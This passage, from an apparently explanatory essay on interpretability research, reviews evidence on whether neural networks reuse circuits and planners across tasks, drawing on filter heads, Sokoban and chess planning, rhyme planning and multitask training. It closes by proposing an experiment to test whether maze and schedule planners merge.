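| Average gap between removing a task's own circuit and removing others' | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

When circuits are made of heads and MLPs, a model seems to use one circuit for every example of a task, but that circuit is about as important for the other tasks. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their tasks, but two examples of the same task use mostly different neurons. A second method for finding circuits also found this contrast, with 78.4% reuse and a gap of 5.4 points for heads and MLPs, compared with 4.5% reuse and a gap of 26.8 points for neurons.

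A large overlap in heads and MLPs is weak evidence for a shared planner. Li and Subramani found that 17 components of Llama-3.2-3B were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLPs. They suggest that such MLPs do general work that every task needs, such as storing facts or putting tokens into a useful format. One of the three shared attention heads sent most of its attention to a marker at the start of the text. The other two attended to relevant words in every task.

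This criticism weakens Merullo and colleagues' finding less than it would weaken a simple count, because they compared only attention heads, and MLPs made up most of the overlap in Li and Subramani's closer look. Merullo and colleagues also mention an earlier circuit for comparing two numbers that had essentially no overlap with the circuit for finding names, so not every pair of tasks shares heads.

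A small overlap in neurons is just as hard to interpret. A maze planner could well activate different neurons for different walls and exits while running the same algorithm. If different neurons always meant different circuits, most examples of a single task would need their own circuit, and a network could not have one planner for mazes even if it solved every maze by the same method.

Describing circuits in terms of sparse features instead of neurons did not settle the question in the one model where Li and Subramani tried it. Sparse features are patterns of activity that researchers extract from a model to get units with clearer meanings than neurons. They were about as specific to a task as neurons and only slightly more consistent within it. The results also depend on the method used to find the circuits. For a given task, the two methods found circuits of heads and MLPs with an average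 overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. This is lower than the average overlap of 0.56 between circuits that the first method found for two different tasks.

Addition was a partial exception to the lack of task-specific components. Li and Subramani removed the heads and MLPs that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit. The models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Some abilities may therefore depend on specialised components even when tasks share most of the model. Li and Subramani didn't test tasks that take several steps, where a planner would be most useful.

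### Moving a goal from one list to another

Copying an activation from one run to another can test for reuse more directly than counting parts. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used this method on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. When they gave it a list of items followed by a request such as "find the fruit", certain attention heads attended to the item that met the request.

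Sharma and colleagues call these filter heads. Each head's query encodes a test, such as "is this a fruit?", which the head matches against keys that describe the items at earlier positions. When the researchers copied the queries from a run about fruit into a run about finding a vehicle in a different list, the model usually chose the fruit in the new list.

Researchers identified 79 filter heads, less than 2% of the model's attention heads, by testing which ones helped it choose objects by type. They then measured how often pasting these heads' queries made the model choose the item that met the new criterion.

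| Test carried by the query | Success |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.86 |
| Person's profession | 0.84 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.58 |
| Person's nationality | 0.50 |
| Words that rhyme | 0.04 |

The same heads can therefore find a fruit or an actor, depending on the query, and the same query works in other lists. It also worked when the second prompt was in a different language or had a different layout. The success rate stayed at 0.80 when the original list had no matching item, so the query didn't simply contain the answer. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model search for either, with a success rate of 0.65.

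The result for rhymes shows that these heads apply tests of meaning but not of sound, although other heads might handle rhymes in a similar way. Sharma and colleagues didn't retrain the model for any of these experiments, so the shared format developed during its ordinary training.

Removal gave similar results. Stopping the filter heads from reading the list reduced accuracy at choosing an item to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% after doing the same to random heads. Accuracy fell to 13.1% for choosing the first item that met the test and to 9.2% for the last. But it fell only to 89.8% for counting matching items, and stayed at 98.6% for checking whether the list contained a match. The model must therefore have other ways of counting and checking for matches, even though one could easily write a program that used the same filter for all these tasks.

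When the question came before the list, pasting queries had almost no effect. In this order, the model could check each item as it read it and store a mark on those that matched. To confirm this, Sharma and colleagues replaced the items' internal states with states from runs that asked different questions. They chose the states so that only one item carried the mark, and that item fit neither the original question nor the one they had pasted in. The model still chose the marked item.

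Filter heads were still somewhat active in these runs. Pasting queries from prompts with the question first into prompts with the question last had a success rate of 0.40. The model therefore has two mechanisms for choosing items, and seems to run both at once.

This is some evidence against the idea that training leaves only one circuit for each job. The filter heads could in principle handle both orders, because the question and the list are always available by the end. But the marks may help with other things, such as predicting the text between the list and the answer. The two mechanisms also aren't strictly duplicates, because one checks items as the model reads them and the other checks them only when the model has to answer.

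### Arithmetic and languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found reuse across an even wider range of tasks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they approximated the model's MLPs with a larger set of sparse features. One feature responds when the model has to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is active on the sum 36 + 59 and also in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement starts at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes.

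The same feature is active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. So the feature was doing part of the addition in a task that doesn't look like arithmetic.

We would expect this from Csordás and colleagues' conclusion about inputs and outputs. References and sums use the same tokens for digits, in both the input and the answer, so the network needs little extra routing. The finding might also explain part of Li and Subramani's low figure for neurons. A model with separate lookup units for 6 + 9 and 3 + 4 can use different neurons for two addition problems while solving both by the same overall method.

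The model may still have more than one addition circuit. A commenter on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about this work, points out that some problems need arithmetic twice. To continue a table, a model may first have to check that earlier rows follow from addition, and then add the numbers in the next row. This may take copies of the arithmetic circuits at different depths, just as looking up two facts in a row may take copies of the lookup circuits.

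Languages are a harder test of sharing because words for the same thing usually have different tokens. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in their simplified circuit diagrams for all three.

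They then took features for "synonym" from an English prompt and used them to replace the features for "opposite". For prompts in all three languages, the model gave a synonym in the same language as the prompt. This suggests that the model represents the operation in a similar way across the languages, though the researchers had to make the new features six times as strong as in the original prompt. The model also seems to treat English as a default, since the shared features have stronger direct connections to English words.

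To see how general this sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. This resembles a shared circuit with language-specific input and output stages. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

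Limited capacity can't explain why the larger model shares more. The larger model may learn more abstract features or have been trained better, and comparing only two models can't distinguish between these explanations.

The amount of overlap also depends on the length of the text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that in English and French paragraphs with the same meaning, the last sentences shared more features across the two languages than the first sentences did. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences shared fewer. If longer texts merely activated more irrelevant features, both comparisons would probably have changed in the same way, so the model does seem to develop a fuller shared representation as it reads. Anthropic presents this result as preliminary.

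*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found shared representations in models trained on different mixtures of languages, even without English or any other dominant language. Intervening on a small set of features in the final layers could change the output language. This again suggests that the middle layers share processing across languages and the final layers produce language-specific output.

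A language model can share circuits between languages, although a small network didn't share an adder between two pairs of inputs. One likely reason is that a language model meets the same concepts in many contexts and languages, which by Saxe and colleagues' argument gives a shared route a much larger head start. Names, numbers and translations also help to establish which words correspond. In Riemenschneider and Frank's experiment, a network aligned two invented languages much more closely once it had a task that fixed which numbers matched.

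Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured sharing. Csordás and colleagues removed individual weights, while Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked at features in an approximate copy of the model. Two circuits with different weights could produce the same feature. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are a biased selection of successes.

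A language model that received mazes and schedules as text could probably share circuits between them more easily than Csordás and colleagues' networks could, because both the problems and the answers would be in words. The model would still have to convert corridors and prerequisites into a common format, which is more work than translating a word.

### From shared parts to a shared planner

Filter heads satisfy part of the definition of a retargetable search routine, since changing only the query changes what they search for. But they only choose from items already in the text. A planner also has to come up with possible steps, keep track of where each one leads, and continue from the most promising. For example, a planner solving a maze has to construct a route because it isn't given a list of routes to choose from.

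A planner could use filter heads at every step, for example to find the remaining jobs whose prerequisites are complete. It could also use an addition circuit to total the cost of a route. These results make it more plausible that planners for different tasks share some parts, but they don't show that the planners share the parts that control the search.

The filter heads and multilingual features come from finished models, so they don't show that training merged anything. Li and Subramani examined snapshots of a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, and found that reuse within a task was highest during the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined. If training steadily merged circuits, one might expect reuse to increase. But they measured reuse across examples of one task, and the model's accuracy was close to guessing for much of training, so this is only weak evidence against merging.

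Snapshots can also falsely suggest a merger. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews a study that followed Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training and found that individual components sometimes changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same. If a head stopped contributing to mazes halfway through training, another head might have taken over the same specialised job. To establish a merger, researchers would have to show that the replacement head was already doing that job for schedules.

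General-purpose components can create the same false impression in a finished network. Suppose the maze planner and the schedule planner each use ten components. They share eight, which filter, copy and add, and each has two of its own that control the search. Even if their search algorithms are completely different, the planners have 8 of 12 components in common, an overlap of 0.67. That is higher than the average of 0.56 between different tasks in Li and Subramani's models. Removing any of the eight shared components could damage both tasks, so a removal test would have to target the components that control the search.

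## Do networks that plan use one planner or several?

Researchers have found planning mechanisms in networks that push boxes, play chess and write rhymes. Most of these networks learned a single game, so they had no planner for a second task that could have merged with the first planner. Studying them can still show how general a learned planner becomes within its domain and which of its parts training duplicates.

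### A planner for pushing boxes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. The agent's recurrent network has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move.

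Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on the network's activations at one square to predict whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones trained only on the board. Together, their predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once and improved when the agent had to stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra runs.

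To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers edited them. They built 200 levels with a short path and a long path, then added activations that marked the short path as one the agent would never take and pointed the agent towards the long one. The agent took the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they edited, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns of similar size. The same kind of edit made the agent push a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of attempts.

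In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a network of the same design builds its plan. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. In some channels, a high number means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction. The table shows how many of the network's 96 channels they assigned to each direction.

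| What the channel represents | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path of a box | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Path of the agent | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Next move, stored at the agent's square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Next move, copied to every square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Another 29 channels combine several directions, eight mark the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

A plan starts as short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets. Recurrent weights then extend each piece by a square or so at a time. If a box will move right from one square, forward weights activate the "right" channel at the square it will move to. Backward weights extend paths in the opposite direction, starting from the target. Other weights extend paths around corners. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another route can replace it. Where two routes compete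 for the same square, they suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the main mechanisms in four more networks that they trained from different starting weights.

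Much of this planner's generality comes from its architecture. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every square, and it reuses those weights on every run. One set of extension weights therefore works for boxes anywhere on the board and at any stage of the plan. Training didn't have to discover this sharing and couldn't have undone it.

A programmer would write one rule for moving a square in direction d, but the network has separate channels and extension weights for each of the four directions. The architecture forces some of this repetition, because a weight that reads the square on the left can't read the square above instead, but it doesn't force the network to have six channels for boxes moving right. Some of those six have different jobs. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves and long-term channels cover later ones, which lets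 the network store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times. Channels that look like duplicates may therefore be necessary.

This network plans paths for boxes and for the agent, which is the closest it comes to having two tasks. The two kinds of path follow different rules, since the agent has to stand to the left of a box to push it right. The network mostly keeps them in separate channels. The removal tests erased both kinds together, so they can't show whether either depends on the other.

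Within Sokoban, the planner is quite general. It accepts any arrangement of targets, and after Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened its extension weights by a factor of 1.4, it solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. But it always plans for the same goal, putting boxes on targets. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an agent of the same design that plays Mini PacMan. Training a single agent on both games would be a much better test of merging.

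### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares like a token.

They selected 22,500 puzzles that a weaker network couldn't solve. In these puzzles, the player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. They took the activations at the square where the third move would land and replaced them with activations from a slightly altered board. This made the network much less likely to choose the right first move. At layer 10, the average effect was large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations at most other squares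 had much less effect.

One attention head in layer 12 carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Deleting that connection often did more damage than deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Jenner and colleagues also counted 22 heads that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves, spread fairly evenly through the layers.

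This spread fits the no-loop objection, since a network that can't return to an earlier layer must encode knight moves in several layers. The 22 knight heads attend to similar squares but may copy different information from them, so they may not be duplicates.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. The same layer-12 head was important for these moves too, and it seemed to respond to the same patterns of squares whether they occurred early or late in the sequence. So the network reuses at least one part of its look-ahead for moves at different distances.

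The network's mechanisms differ more between kinds of position. The layer-12 head matters most when the sequence ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active when it doesn't. When all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. For some patterns, no single head has a strong effect. The network seems to have specialised parts for different cases, though a chess player might regard them all as the same skill.

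Cruz also looked at positions with two good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network evaluates both lines, as a search would, although Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

### When narrow rules are enough

Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles because they expected look-ahead to be most useful there, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. It may well handle ordinary positions with rules of thumb. They also cite earlier evidence that networks in which each layer adds its output to a running total, such as transformers, tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits. So Leela could look ahead in some positions and also contain a large collection of narrow heuristics.

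The undated blog post *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find a retargetable planner in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent has to gather resources, make tools, fight monsters and stay alive, so it would benefit from a planner that could serve many goals. Its transformer has about 5 million weights and was trained for a billion steps.

The first approach was to look for the current goal in the agent's activations. Linear probes predicted likely goals accurately, but so did probes given only the agent's observations, since the situation often makes the best next action obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

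The second approach was to examine the weights. The researchers retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. They then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring 500 to 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for it to match the retrained copy on the new reward.

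*Searching for Goals* interprets this as evidence of partly retargetable reflexes without retargetable long-range planning. The weights seemed tied to particular goals the agent had learned, such as gathering coal, with no sign of a shared set that could serve any goal.

The small number of weights doesn't by itself count against a shared planner, because changing a shared planner's goal might also require only a few new weights, at the point where the goal enters. The two explanations predict different behavior when a goal takes several steps the agent has never combined before. A planner could work out those steps, while a stronger reflex for killing cows would help only when a cow was nearby. The post calls the weight experiments inconclusive on whether the agent has goal information that could be used to control it.

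Training data also affect whether a network learns to search at all. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that transformers could learn to find paths in almost any graph, but only when the researchers constructed the training examples so that shortcuts didn't work. If the widest corridor leads toward the exit in most of a dataset's mazes, a network can do well by following wide corridors, without learning a maze planner that other tasks could share.

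Different tasks can still share narrow rules. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature specifically for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and the model uses it in many contexts. A network could likewise solve mazes and scheduling problems with one set of narrow rules. Removing those rules would make the network worse at both tasks, even though it had no general search routine.

### Planning a rhyme

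Language models are a better place to look for sharing across tasks, because one model handles many kinds of text. In the best-known example of planning in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a first line that ended in "grab it" and wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that features for possible rhyming words were already active at the line break. Replacing these features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

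Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for similar mechanisms in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They required evidence that a model's internal representation of a later word caused the model both to produce that word (which they call forward planning) and to choose earlier words that suit it (backward planning).

In the simplest test, the model must predict the next word after "Someone who handles financial records is". It has to choose "an" over "a" because it is about to write "accountant". Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In that model, features for "accountant" activated features for "an", and switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights often failed, but multiplying the same kind of feature by five greatly improved their answers,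 so they seem to have had the beginnings of the mechanism.

For rhyming couplets, the model instead attended back to the end of the first line as it neared the end of the second, and retrieved the rhyme sound. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound. The two largest models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so there was little sign of backward planning.

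Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, starting with tasks that are common or important for the training loss. The circuits often follow a similar pattern, in which features for a planned word activate features that prepare for it, but the model doesn't use exactly the same circuit for every planning task. This is the most direct evidence that a language model has several planning mechanisms rather than one. However, it comes mainly from comparing the circuits for each task, and removing one circuit while measuring the other task would be a stronger test. The tasks are also very short. Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning only one word ahead, so there is no sequence of steps to compare.

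Different models use different mechanisms even for the same task. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested rhyming in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, at sizes of up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a different couplet, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, so the information at the line break had almost no effect on what they wrote.

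In Gemma, five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information to the line break. Replacing any one of them, or the top three together, had no measurable effect, but replacing all five changed the rhyme in 46% of attempts. Testing heads one at a time would have missed this mechanism, and could miss a shared planner in the same way.

*What's the plan?* (2026) found signs of planning in rhyme and question answering even in the smallest models it tested, and stronger signs in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. It suggests that rhyming may involve a general mechanism, in the sense that it recurs in different models. This doesn't show that any one model uses the same circuit for rhymes and questions.

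*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) compared how one model, Llama 3.2 1B, chooses a rhyme and recalls a fact. In both tasks, one part of the network selected an answer, and later attention heads carried it to the output without correcting it. Five heads appeared repeatedly in the rhyming tests, and none of them was among the ten most important for recalling facts.

This looks like the same pattern produced by different parts, but it is weak evidence about planners. Recalling a fact doesn't require a plan. The rhyming results for this model come from only four prompts, each with a different leading head, so the model didn't have one consistent set of heads even for rhymes. One of those leading heads was also the most important head for facts. A correction in July 2026 added that changing activations at the line break has no effect in the models Jacopin tested.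 Changing them at the last token before the rhyme did work, but at that point it is hard to distinguish planning a word from choosing the next one.

### One network trained on several problems

Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, trained a single network on 30 textbook algorithms, including ones for finding shortest paths and scheduling tasks. Each algorithm had its own encoder and decoder, made mostly of linear layers, but all 30 shared one processor with the same weights, which ran repeatedly, one step at a time. On average, this network matched networks trained on one algorithm each, even on problems four times as large as those in training.

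This is essentially the design with one planner and a translator for each task, so it shows that the design can work, but not that training would produce it, because Ibarz and colleagues built it in. The translators could also be small only because the benchmark presents every problem as a graph, so people had already done most of the translation. And the processor might contain many separate routines. Training rewarded the network for reproducing each algorithm's intermediate steps, so it couldn't replace a scheduling method with a path-finding one.

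Ibarz and colleagues also describe an earlier study of two nearly duplicate algorithms. Breadth-first search finds the path with the fewest links, and the Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest path when links have different lengths. If all the lengths are equal, the two do the same job. In that study, a network learned the two algorithms better together than separately, as one would expect if they shared a circuit.

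Learning tasks together may help less when the tasks are less similar. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) found that training on a compatible pair of tasks reduced the model size needed by a factor of two to seven. Pairing a hard task, such as addition, with an easy one, such as finding a maximum, helped, but pairing two hard tasks didn't. Solving mazes and making schedules are both hard, so a network might gain little from learning them together unless it learned what they have in common.

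The order of training can also determine whether two tasks share a circuit. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. Four worked examples in the input showed which one to copy. Some networks were trained on both tasks equally often throughout. Others started with 90% copy-last examples and moved gradually to an even mixture. The researchers then removed the second layer's attention block by replacing its output with an average.

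| Training | Copy-first accuracy after removal | Copy-last accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Even mixture throughout | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Mostly copy-last at first | 2.06% | 99.1% |

In networks trained on an even mixture of the two tasks, both tasks depended on the attention block. In networks trained on copy-last first, only copy-first depended on it, and copy-last ran mainly through the MLP. Copying activations between runs showed the same pattern, although the two circuits overlapped somewhat in the networks trained on copy-last first. The even-mixture results cover only the 22 of 100 networks that learned to generalise.

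A network that copied the first or last symbol at random would score about 50%, so the figures of 51.9% and 42.9% may have another explanation. The shared attention block may have selected which rule to apply, while other parts of the network could still copy from either end. For mazes and schedules, the equivalent would be a shared circuit that detects the type of problem rather than a shared planner.

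Learning the tasks one after the other kept the circuits in these networks more separate. A network that learned mazes first might have been expected to build its schedule planner from its maze planner, as the reasoning model built on an existing signal when it learned to backtrack. The circuits were still separate when the mixture became even, but that happened only at the end of training, so they had little time to merge.

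### Testing a maze planner and a schedule planner

Ibarz and colleagues trained one network on path-finding and scheduling, and Bruijns and colleagues removed part of a network and measured its performance on both tasks. It is unclear whether anyone has combined these methods to test whether two learned planners merge.

The experiment should start with networks small enough to train many times but able to solve real planning problems. The models in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) are one possible starting point. The best design has 13.6 million weights and runs a block of layers repeatedly. It found shortest paths in 84.7% of difficult 30 × 30 mazes, compared with 8% for a network without the loop. The paper also encodes mazes, Sudoku and several other problems in a common token format, which could be used for schedules too.

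Both tasks need examples that rule out shortcuts and tests on larger problems than those in training, because high accuracy on familiar sizes isn't enough to show that a network has a general planner. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared versions of a network on an arithmetic puzzle, changing only how far the error signal travelled back through the loop. One version scored 99.6% on familiar kinds of puzzle but 17.9% on unfamiliar ones, while another scored 96.3% and 71.2%. A network like the first might have no general planner to merge.

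Researchers would then look for the maze planner using mazes alone, remove it, and measure the effect on schedules. They would also need control tasks that use the same basic tools without planning, such as adding up the costs of a given route or picking the cheapest job from a list. A simple score for sharing is

S = (D_schedule − D_control) / (D_maze − D_control),

where each D is the number of percentage points by which accuracy falls. Suppose removing the maze planner lowers accuracy by 80 points on mazes, 60 on schedules and 5 on the control tasks. Then S = 55/75, or about 0.73. A score near 1 means that schedules depend on the maze planner about as much as mazes do, and a score near 0 means that they hardly depend on it. The researchers should also remove the schedule planner and measure mazes, because one task could rely on the other's planner without the reverse being true.

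To test merging, the researchers need to start with networks that have separate planners. They could try introducing the tasks one at a time, as Bruijns and colleagues did, and keep only the networks in which S is near 0 in both directions. They would then train these networks for much longer on an even mixture of the tasks and measure S at regular intervals, searching for the planners again each time. If the planners merged, S would rise while accuracy on both tasks stayed high.

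To find out what causes any merging, they could vary three things.

| What varies | Possible settings | Result expected if it affects merging |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0, 0.1 and 1 | S stays low at 0 and rises sooner at 1 |
| Width | Barely room for two planners, twice as wide, eight times as wide | S rises sooner in narrower networks |
| Similarity | Mazes in two sets of symbols, mazes and schedules, mazes and Sudoku | S rises most for the two kinds of maze |

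Changing one factor at a time from a common middle setting gives seven combinations, so the experiment would need 35 networks with five for each combination. Copies of the same network with different amounts of weight decay would make the cleanest comparison, because they would start with identical planners.

Planners for two kinds of maze that differ only in their symbols are the easiest to merge, since they could be exact duplicates. If S stayed near 0 even for these, after long training with strong weight decay in a narrow network, there would be little reason to expect planners for mazes and schedules to merge. If S rose for the two kinds of maze but not for mazes and schedules, the differences between the tasks would be the obstacle. The researchers could then give the network mazes and schedules already written as graphs, to see whether the need to translate them had kept the planners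 separate.
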